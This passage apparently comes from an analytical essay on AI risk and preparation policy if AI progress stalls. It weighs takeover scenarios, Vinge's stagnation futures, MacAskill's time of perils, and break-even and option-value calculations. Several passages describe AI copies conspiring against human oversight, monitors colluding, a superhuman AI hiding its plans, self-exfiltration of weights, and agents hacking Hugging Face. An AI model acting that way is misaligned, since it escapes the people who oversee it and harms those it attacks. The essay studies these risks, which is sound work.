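*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* breaks the argument into four steps. Companies have to roll out human-level AI quickly, they need enough spare servers to run it in huge numbers, the AIs have to gather resources in places safe from people, and human oversight has to fail while the copies conspire. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6 per cent. The figures are only an illustration, but they show that the argument establishes a danger without establishing that it is likely. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky thinks things have roughly even odds of going well even if people stay reckless.

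The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of a sudden new population and see AI as a "normal technology". In Genewein and colleagues' summary of this view, AI's effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI can do from the power that people give it. They expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI in their most important work, and to limit it with ordinary safeguards such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs.

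This is a strong reply if adoption is slow, because an AI that cannot move money or run machinery has to gain those powers before it can misuse them. It is weaker for AI companies, which already let thousands of agents write and run code. It also assumes that the safeguards hold, and OpenAI's failed in July.

The disagreement depends largely on whether copies would cooperate against people. Copies of one model share their training, so a fault that made one hostile might affect them all at once. Developers could use a different model as a monitor, but that helps only if the monitor doesn't have the same fault or join in. Experiments on today's models can test both possibilities long before human-level AI exists.

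### Other risks at and above human level

A human-level ceiling would disrupt work much more than a halt today, because AI could do any job that a person can do remotely. Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues imagine AI levelling off slightly below the ability of the smartest people. By the middle of 2027, companies have almost stopped hiring for office work, and many young adults spend most of the day with artificial friends and entertainment. Their timeline, in which hiring for such work falls by more than two-thirds by autumn 2026, was too fast. But the scenario illustrates that AI doesn't need to match the best scientists to replace most office workers. People in the story who feared superintelligence are relieved that progress has stalled, though on Karnofsky's argument their relief would be premature.

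Whoever controlled such a workforce would also need fewer people to obey them. Rulers now depend on officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders, but AI could replace many of them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill warned that advanced AI could concentrate power in one company, one country or the AI systems themselves. Misuse would also rise, because a small group could run the equivalent of a large team of experts.

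If AI progress stopped well above human level, the halt would come too late to prevent the main danger. Such an AI might outwit its overseers, invent new weapons or hide its plans until nobody could stop it. Its developer could also gain a lasting advantage before rivals reached the same ceiling. But an AI that did what people wanted could protect them from weaker hostile systems and help countries check that others were keeping to treaties.

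Some arguments that superintelligence would be safe depend on progress not stopping too early. Vinge thought AIs would become wise enough to keep people alive as a backup. When an interviewer asked how long AIs would be clever enough to kill everyone but not yet wise enough to refrain, he answered, "About four hours." If progress stopped during those four hours, the dangerous period could last indefinitely.

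### Vinge's futures without superintelligence

Vinge used "Singularity" for the point at which technology produces minds that surpass people in every intellectual and creative respect. Although he still considered this the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) describes an alternative he called the Age of Failed Dreams. In this scenario, large software projects keep failing, so customers stop buying faster computers that nobody can use properly. Chip makers slow their research, and hardware stagnates short of any physical limit. This cause looks much less likely now that AI can write software, but other causes could also lead to the futures he described.

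In the first, A Return to MADness, environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation. MAD stands for mutually assured destruction, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker. The policy fails one "bad afternoon", and the survivors gradually die out. Vinge thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world escaped nuclear war between 1970 and 1990, when tens of thousands of nuclear weapons could have been used within days.

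In the Golden Age, his hopeful case, education and better communication make people wiser, and the population falls peacefully to about three billion, with a high standard of living everywhere. He recommended research on longer, healthier lives, because people who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about what happens then.

Vinge considered The Wheel of Time the most probable of the three scenarios. In it, civilisation repeatedly suffers disasters and recovers, and its heroes are archaeologists and people who salvage old software. This is close to Bostrom's recurrent collapse. Vinge admitted that almost nothing is known about such cycles, except that the worst disaster could kill everyone.

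His remedy was to build self-sufficient settlements away from Earth. He argued that people have only one civilisation to learn from and can't safely experiment with it. Many separate settlements could survive each other's disasters and share what they learned. He wanted governments to reject any large programme of human spaceflight that did not first aim to cut launch costs, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, at least tenfold. He suggested encouraging this with prizes and guaranteed purchases of launches. He conceded that cheap access to space would itself be close to a weapon of mass destruction.

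Launch prices have since fallen several-fold, but no settlement off Earth is close to supporting itself. Settlements would protect humanity best against disasters confined to one planet, such as nuclear war or a pandemic. They would help much less against a hostile AI, which could reach them by radio.

### Whether stagnation prolongs the danger

MacAskill makes a related argument about technology as a whole in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if they stop and will be safe only at the top. People may already be able to make weapons that could end civilisation, but not yet be able to defend against them. Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* likewise argues that growth leads to safety and that stagnation is the riskier choice. The New Republic's critical review of MacAskill's book,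 *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, notes how much he fears technological stagnation.

The argument relies on what philosophers call the time of perils, a period of unusually high risk that ends if humanity survives it. *Time of perils* lists reasons the risk might later fall, including space settlement, AI that defends people against hostile AI, and technology that makes treaties enforceable for a very long time. All three need technology that does not exist yet, so a permanent halt could prevent them.

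Suppose the perilous period carries a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The total chance is 10 per cent over 50 years and 63 per cent over 500. A twenty-year halt adds only about 4 per cent, so the argument is much stronger against lasting stagnation than against a pause.

Progress carries its own risks, which a halt may avoid or reduce. Suppose building superintelligence carries a one-off 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, whenever it is built. If a twenty-year halt beforehand gave people time to prepare and cut that risk to about 6.3 per cent, the total risk would be unchanged. A larger cut would make the halt safer than going straight ahead.

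Thorstad challenges the time of perils hypothesis itself, arguing that the usual reasons for it, such as growth and space settlement, do not show that risk will fall steeply and stay low for a very long time. If he is right, continued progress may never bring lasting safety, in which case stagnation would not prolong the danger. But even a modest fall in risk would be worth having, so this objection weakens MacAskill's argument without reversing it.

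A halt in AI also need not stop other technology. Researchers could still use existing AI to improve vaccines and wastewater screening and to make rockets cheaper. MacAskill's argument applies fully only if AI is the only practical route to the defences humanity needs, or if whatever stopped AI also stopped other research.

### Equating "no superintelligence" with "no catastrophe"

Forecasters often estimate the chance of superintelligence, multiply it by the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and call the result the total risk from AI. Suppose they give superintelligence a 60 per cent chance, and catastrophe a 10 per cent chance if it arrives. The result is 6 per cent, but only if AI is harmless in the other 40 per cent of cases. If those cases carry a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe from engineered pandemics, cyberattacks or large numbers of human-level AIs, the total is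 7.6 per cent, and the forecasters have missed about a fifth of the risk.

Forecasters make this mistake when they describe a plateau only as a relief or a disappointment and give no figure for its risk, or when they treat every level below superintelligence as equally safe. Karnofsky's argument gives little reason to fear a takeover by today's AI, but a halt just below human level could leave billions of cheap AI workers that fall short of people in only a few respects. A forecaster who expects progress to stop should therefore say at what level and estimate each of the four risks there.

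## Deciding what preparation is worth if progress may stop

Preparing for more powerful AI costs money now, and some of the work will be unnecessary if progress stops. Governments and companies have to decide how much a possible halt should change their plans. The chance of a halt usually matters less than how much good the preparation would do if progress continued.

### The break-even calculation

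Suppose a measure costs C, brings a benefit B if progress continues and a smaller benefit b if it stops. If p is the chance of a halt, the measure is worth its cost when:

(1 − p)B + pb > C

If C is 1, B is 5 and b is 0.5, the measure is worth taking as long as p is below (B − C)/(B − b) = 4/4.5, or 89 per cent. At a 20 per cent chance of a halt, the expected benefit is 4.1, about four times the cost.

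Only a lasting halt that comes before the danger matters for this decision. With a 4 per cent chance of such a halt each year, the chance that it would come first was 22 per cent for a capability with an even chance of arriving within five years, and 54 per cent for one with an even chance of arriving within twenty. Both are far below 89 per cent.

Critics of such preparation often think B is small, because the danger is remote or the measure wouldn't prevent it. They rarely claim that a halt is 89 per cent likely. The table varies B and holds C at 1 and b at 0.5.

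| Benefit if progress continues (B) | Chance of a halt at which the measure stops paying |
|---|---|
| 20 | 97% |
| 5 | 89% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 1.1 | 17% |
| 1 or less | Never pays |

If the chance of a halt is 22 per cent, the measure fails only when B is below 1.14. Estimates of B can easily be wrong by much more than that. Suppose a $1 billion programme would prevent one in a hundred of the cases in which a $10 trillion catastrophe would otherwise happen. If the catastrophe has a 5 per cent chance, the programme saves $5 billion on average. If the chance is ten times lower, at 0.5 per cent, it saves $0.5 billion and isn't worth the money even if progress is certain to continue. With a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the programme would still be worth funding if the chance of a halt rose tenfold, from 5 to 50 per cent.

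Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI catastrophes have no useful reference class and no precise model, so estimates of the risk are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a strong objection to any exact value of B, but people can use a break-even calculation without agreeing on exact values, because it shows which disagreements would change the decision. If two officials accept that B is about 5, both should fund the measure, even if one puts the chance of a halt at 5 per cent and the other at 50.

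When a budget can't cover every measure, a lower chance of a halt is enough to change the decision. Suppose a second measure also costs 1, and brings 4 if progress continues and 3 if it stops. The first measure is better if progress is sure to continue, but the second is better once the chance of a halt passes 29 per cent. At that point, both are still well worth their cost. A forecast of a halt is therefore more useful for choosing between measures than for deciding whether to prepare at all.

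### Which measures keep their value

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead of relying on probabilities. Resilience means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. They describe three groups of measures as "no regret" policies. The first protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets. The second builds knowledge and skill, for example through research on AI risks and more technical experts in government. The third is direct protections, such as early warning systems and accident reporting. They separately discuss open model releases and other ways of promoting competition, because these could make a superintelligence harder to control.

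A no-regret measure is one for which both B and b exceed C, so it is worth taking whatever the value of p. The next table gives rough judgements of how much value seven measures would keep if AI stayed at today's level for decades.

| Measure | Value kept in a halt | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and biological defence | Nearly all, or more | Existing AI spreads, and attackers' AI stops improving |
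| Incident reporting | Most | More people run AI agents, often with less care |
| Worker support | Much | Cheaper AI still replaces some work, and a crash would cost jobs too |
| Evaluation | About half | Fewer new models need tests, but old ones get new tools and uses |
| Security of model weights | Much at first, then little | Rivals reach the same level within months |
| Research aimed only at superhuman systems | Almost none, unless progress resumes | The systems it concerns never arrive |
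| Emergency powers | None, or less than none | Governments could use the powers for something else |

Cyber and biological defences are worth having even if AI progress stops, because they would also help against attackers who never use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recommend AI-assisted security tests for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for experts who report flaws in these systems. For biology, they suggest better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of dangerous materials, and checks by trusted experts for gaps in these controls.

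Governments may still neglect these defences. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. The measures that keep most of their value if AI progress stops may therefore be among the hardest to put in place.

Protecting model weights from theft is worth less than one might expect if progress stops. Open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to eight months, so a thief would gain little from stealing a frontier model a year after progress stopped. Theft would matter for longer if developers stopped publishing the weights of dangerous models.

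Evaluators would still have work to do during a halt, because a model's abilities depend partly on its tools, and existing models would need retesting when they were given new ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that scans computer networks, which would make it easier for a hostile AI to copy its own weights to another computer.

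The chance of a halt matters most for measures that would do harm if progress stopped. Suppose a law that lets a government seize data centres costs 1 unit and brings benefits worth 2 if progress continues. If the law became useless in a halt, it would be worth passing as long as the chance of a halt was below 50 per cent. If officials would instead misuse it in a halt and do harm worth 5, that chance would have to be below about 14 per cent, a figure well within the range of reasonable estimates. An expiry date would reduce that harm unless legislators renewed the law each time.

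### Google DeepMind's claim of graceful failure

Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's technical plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI. They assume that developers will keep improving AI with current methods, which combine learning and search with more computing power, more data and better algorithms. If those methods stop producing progress, they say, many of the research investments behind the plan would become less relevant. But they expect the approach to "fail relatively gracefully", because there would also be less need to prevent severe harm.

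This follows almost directly from how they define the wall. In their definition, progress slows to an indefinite crawl before AI can do severe harm, meaning harm significant to humanity as a whole. If AI never becomes that dangerous, the main loss is the cost of the research. The definition leaves out a wall that arrives after AI has become dangerous but before anyone has made it safe.

By the end of 2026, AI has moved closer to that danger. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models might soon be capable of cyberattacks, and noted that AI had already found at least one previously unknown flaw in real software. A year later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The attack fell far short of severe harm, so it doesn't refute the claim. But a halt now would leave the world with some of the abilities the plan is meant to contain.

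Much of Google DeepMind's plan would still be useful if AI progress stopped. Developers could keep monitoring their models, limiting who may use the riskiest ones and helping to repair critical infrastructure. The part most likely to be wasted is amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge the work of AI that is more capable than they are. Google DeepMind has reduced the work it might waste by favouring methods that fit easily into current training, and by putting off work on dangers specific to superintelligence until there is more evidence about them.

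The plan is weaker against misuse during a halt. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes dangerous capabilities will appear in frontier models built by a few central developers, who can control access. As existing capabilities spread, controls at the leading companies would protect people less each year.

A halt could also lead to a different kind of AI. Shah and colleagues say that a change of methods would be more serious for their plan than a halt, because many of the plan's parts would no longer be appropriate. They consider such a change unlikely, partly because the success of today's methods gives companies little reason to invest in alternatives. A halt would give companies a reason to invest in them. Researchers could spend a few years of little progress developing a new method, then advance rapidly with systems that existing safety techniques do not fit. Making hospitals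 and power grids safer would still help, since those protections don't depend on how the AI works.

### Putting effort where it changes most

Many people who work on AI safety plan for futures in which progress continues, even if they think a halt is quite possible, because they expect their work to achieve more in those futures. Suppose the benefit of the work is 5 units if progress continues (B) and 0.5 if it halts (b), and the chance of a halt is 20 per cent. The futures without a halt then account for 4 of the 4.1 units of expected benefit, so someone doing this kind of work can reasonably ignore the halt.

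*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, applies similar reasoning to when AI might fully automate AI research, comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045. It defines leverage as the impact that effort would have if a particular scenario came true. A planner then has to multiply leverage by the scenario's probability. Earlier dates leave more risk for people to reduce, but later dates give safety researchers time to increase their numbers, money and knowledge.

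Forethought estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, mainly because very fast progress could let a few people seize power. Cutting the risk of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks experienced researchers could achieve the larger cut in the 2027 scenario but donors probably could not, because new projects take time to absorb money. It calls its note rough and is not very confident in the results.

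The argument for concentrating on continued progress works only if b is small, which is untrue of cyber and biological defence. It also uses averages, but a person choosing what to do next needs to know what one more worker would add. If hundreds of people are preparing for rapid progress and almost nobody for a long halt, the next person might achieve more by preparing for a halt.

The value of preparing now also depends on whether the work can wait. *Different strategies in AI safety pay off on different timescales*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that little is lost by putting off work that will matter only if powerful AI is far away. Forethought replies that some of this work, such as building up AI safety research in China, takes so long to produce results that people should start now.

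Waiting is also risky for donors, who could have much less money to pay for defences once progress stops. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which funds much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, enough to multiply its resources two- to sixfold in eight years. But part of its wealth depends on shares in AI companies, whose value could collapse in a halt.

Someone could also defer every problem except controlling AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers the argument that an aligned superintelligence, one that does what people want, could solve the other problems, while a catastrophically misaligned one would make them irrelevant. A third possibility is that progress halts and superintelligence never arrives. If the chance of this is 22 per cent, deferring work on engineered pandemics, for example, leaves the same chance that the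 work will not have been done and there will be no superintelligence to help with it.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Some choices can wait until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and separate work by the economist Claude Henry the same year showed that being able to wait has a value of its own. The standard example is a government deciding whether to clear a forest for farming, which it can do later but cannot undo. If the government will soon know more about what the forest is worth, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, because the government can still act on what it learns. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

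The chapter *Quasi-option value*, from the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, lists three conditions for the effect: an uncertain outcome, an irreversible choice, and a chance to learn by waiting. The effect doesn't require people to dislike risk.

Releasing a model's weights is a close parallel, since nobody can recall them. Suppose release is worth 10 if the model is harmless and −8 if it is dangerous, with equal chances. Releasing now is worth 1 on average, and never releasing is worth 0. If a year of tests would show whether the model is dangerous, the developer could wait and release it only if it is harmless. If the delay loses 1 in benefits, waiting is worth 0.5 × (10 − 1) = 4.5. That is 3.5 more than releasing now, the better of the two immediate choices. Economists call this difference the quasi-option value.

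The same reasoning counts against restrictions that would be hard to lift. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a pause presented as brief could become permanent, because the people in charge might prefer to wait a little longer each time the date for resuming arrived. He thinks this is least likely when a leading company pauses alone, since its pause ends once a competitor catches up, and most likely under a strictly enforced worldwide ban, since development would not continue anywhere. But a lead of a few months gives a company little time to learn, so choosing between these pauses means weighing how easily a pause can be reversed against how long it lasts.

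Preparing and waiting can both cause irreversible losses. The OECD makes this point about climate change, where waiting avoids spending on controls that may prove unnecessary but allows lasting damage if warming is serious. A government that builds a system for tracking AI chips cannot recover the money if progress stops. If it waits and progress continues, it may be unable to find chips that companies have already sold. The irreversibility effect therefore supports both acting and waiting, and the government can choose between them only by estimating the two losses.

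The value of waiting also depends on how people learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. But people learn much of what they know about AI by building and testing it. Suppose the developer in the example has a probability q of learning the truth during the year, and otherwise releases the model late, for an average value of 0.5. Waiting is then worth 4.5q + 0.5(1 − q), which beats immediate release only if q is above 12.5 per cent. Delaying release while tests continue could easily meet that condition, but a ban that also stopped the tests might not.

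Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In one of his models, developers test the system each time they have reduced its danger by a fifth, and launch it earlier or later depending on the results. This gives better outcomes than launching without tests, but Bostrom stresses that it works only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

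Governments can also prepare in stages. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a company that can adopt AI fully, wait, or pay for a small pilot project to learn how to use AI. Suppose a centre for testing superhuman systems would be worth 1.5 if progress continued and nothing in a halt, and the chance of a halt is 40 per cent. Building it now for 1 loses 0.1 on average. Spending 0.2 on designs and staff now, then another 0.9 only if progress continues, gains 0.16 on average, even though the full centre costs 1.1 this way.

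This depends on being able to finish in time. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites earlier research showing that a decision made in stages is a real option only if the later choice is genuine and the possible loss is limited. A government that needs three years to complete the centre but will have only one year's warning does not have that option.

There is little evidence on how large the effect is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which irreversibility justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. A survey of 158 people about water quality at an Iowa lake found a much larger effect. If AI resembles the forest case, better estimates of B would improve decisions more than a precise quasi-option value would.

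### The costs of preparing for what does not come

Some preparation costs only money, while other measures delay AI and its benefits. Bostrom estimates the harm from delay by counting only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise their average remaining life from 40 to 1,400 years. Under that assumption, launching it at once would increase their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent.

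A threshold that high doesn't make an immediate launch the best choice, because safety research could reduce the risk first. In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[P(m + r)/(m − n)]

P is the initial risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m is today's death rate of 1/40 a year, and n is the later death rate of 1/1,400 a year. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. At the same rate of decline, the best delay is eight months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, and it is best not to delay if the risk starts at 5 per cent.

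Bostrom's formula leaves out the chance that people lose the opportunity for good while they wait, for example because a pause becomes a permanent ban. Adding a 1 per cent annual risk of this cuts the delay from 9.4 years to 6.9, and a 4 per cent annual risk cuts it to 2.8. So on Bostrom's assumptions, the possibility of a lasting halt is a reason to wait less.

Those assumptions largely determine the result. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 33 per cent. Counting future generations would lower it much further, because extinction would prevent their lives too. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors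 would have to be considered. The mathematician Olle Häggström still reads the paper as a case for speeding up AI, which his *Full speed ahead* calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

Preparation can also concentrate authority. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected harms before they are demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Their example is encryption, which the American government once tried to keep from spreading because criminals could use it. It imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later governments undid most of the restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

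That restriction was at least reversible. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on powerful AI would have to become steadily more intrusive, because the methods are widely known and AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They expect restrictions to delay such AI by only a few months, so they would put the effort into resilience. Their case is weaker if one model could do irreparable damage, since a few months' delay might be enough to fix the most dangerous flaws.

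Support for resilience doesn't depend on sharing their view of AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects their premise but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, because attackers will improve and defenders have to keep up. People who disagree strongly about B can therefore agree on some measures.

A false alarm also damages credibility. Bostrom suggests that if a pause came too early, people might conclude it was pointless and refuse a later one that they needed. Even an unheeded call for a pause could discredit those who made it if no catastrophe followed. People who issue warnings can limit this damage by stating a probability and the conditions under which they would withdraw the warning. For example, a stall in 2028 would disprove a forecast that disaster was certain by 2030, but not a forecast that it had a 10 per cent chance unless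 progress stopped.

### Treating a possible halt as a certain one

People who call preparation for stronger AI premature because progress may be about to stall are treating a possible halt as a certain one. They give no probability for the halt and no estimate of what the preparation would achieve if progress continued. Supporters of preparation make a similar mistake when they defend every measure because progress might continue, without asking which measures would do harm if it stopped.

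A good decision to prepare can look wasteful in hindsight. Suppose preparation costs 1 (C) and returns 5 if progress continues (B) or 0.5 if it halts (b), and the chance of a halt is 60 per cent. Preparation then returns 2.3 on average, more than twice its cost, but it will probably recover only half. An auditor who considered only that result would call the spending wasteful. A fairer auditor would use the probabilities that were reasonable at the time, and check whether officials stopped spending once they had good evidence of a lasting halt.
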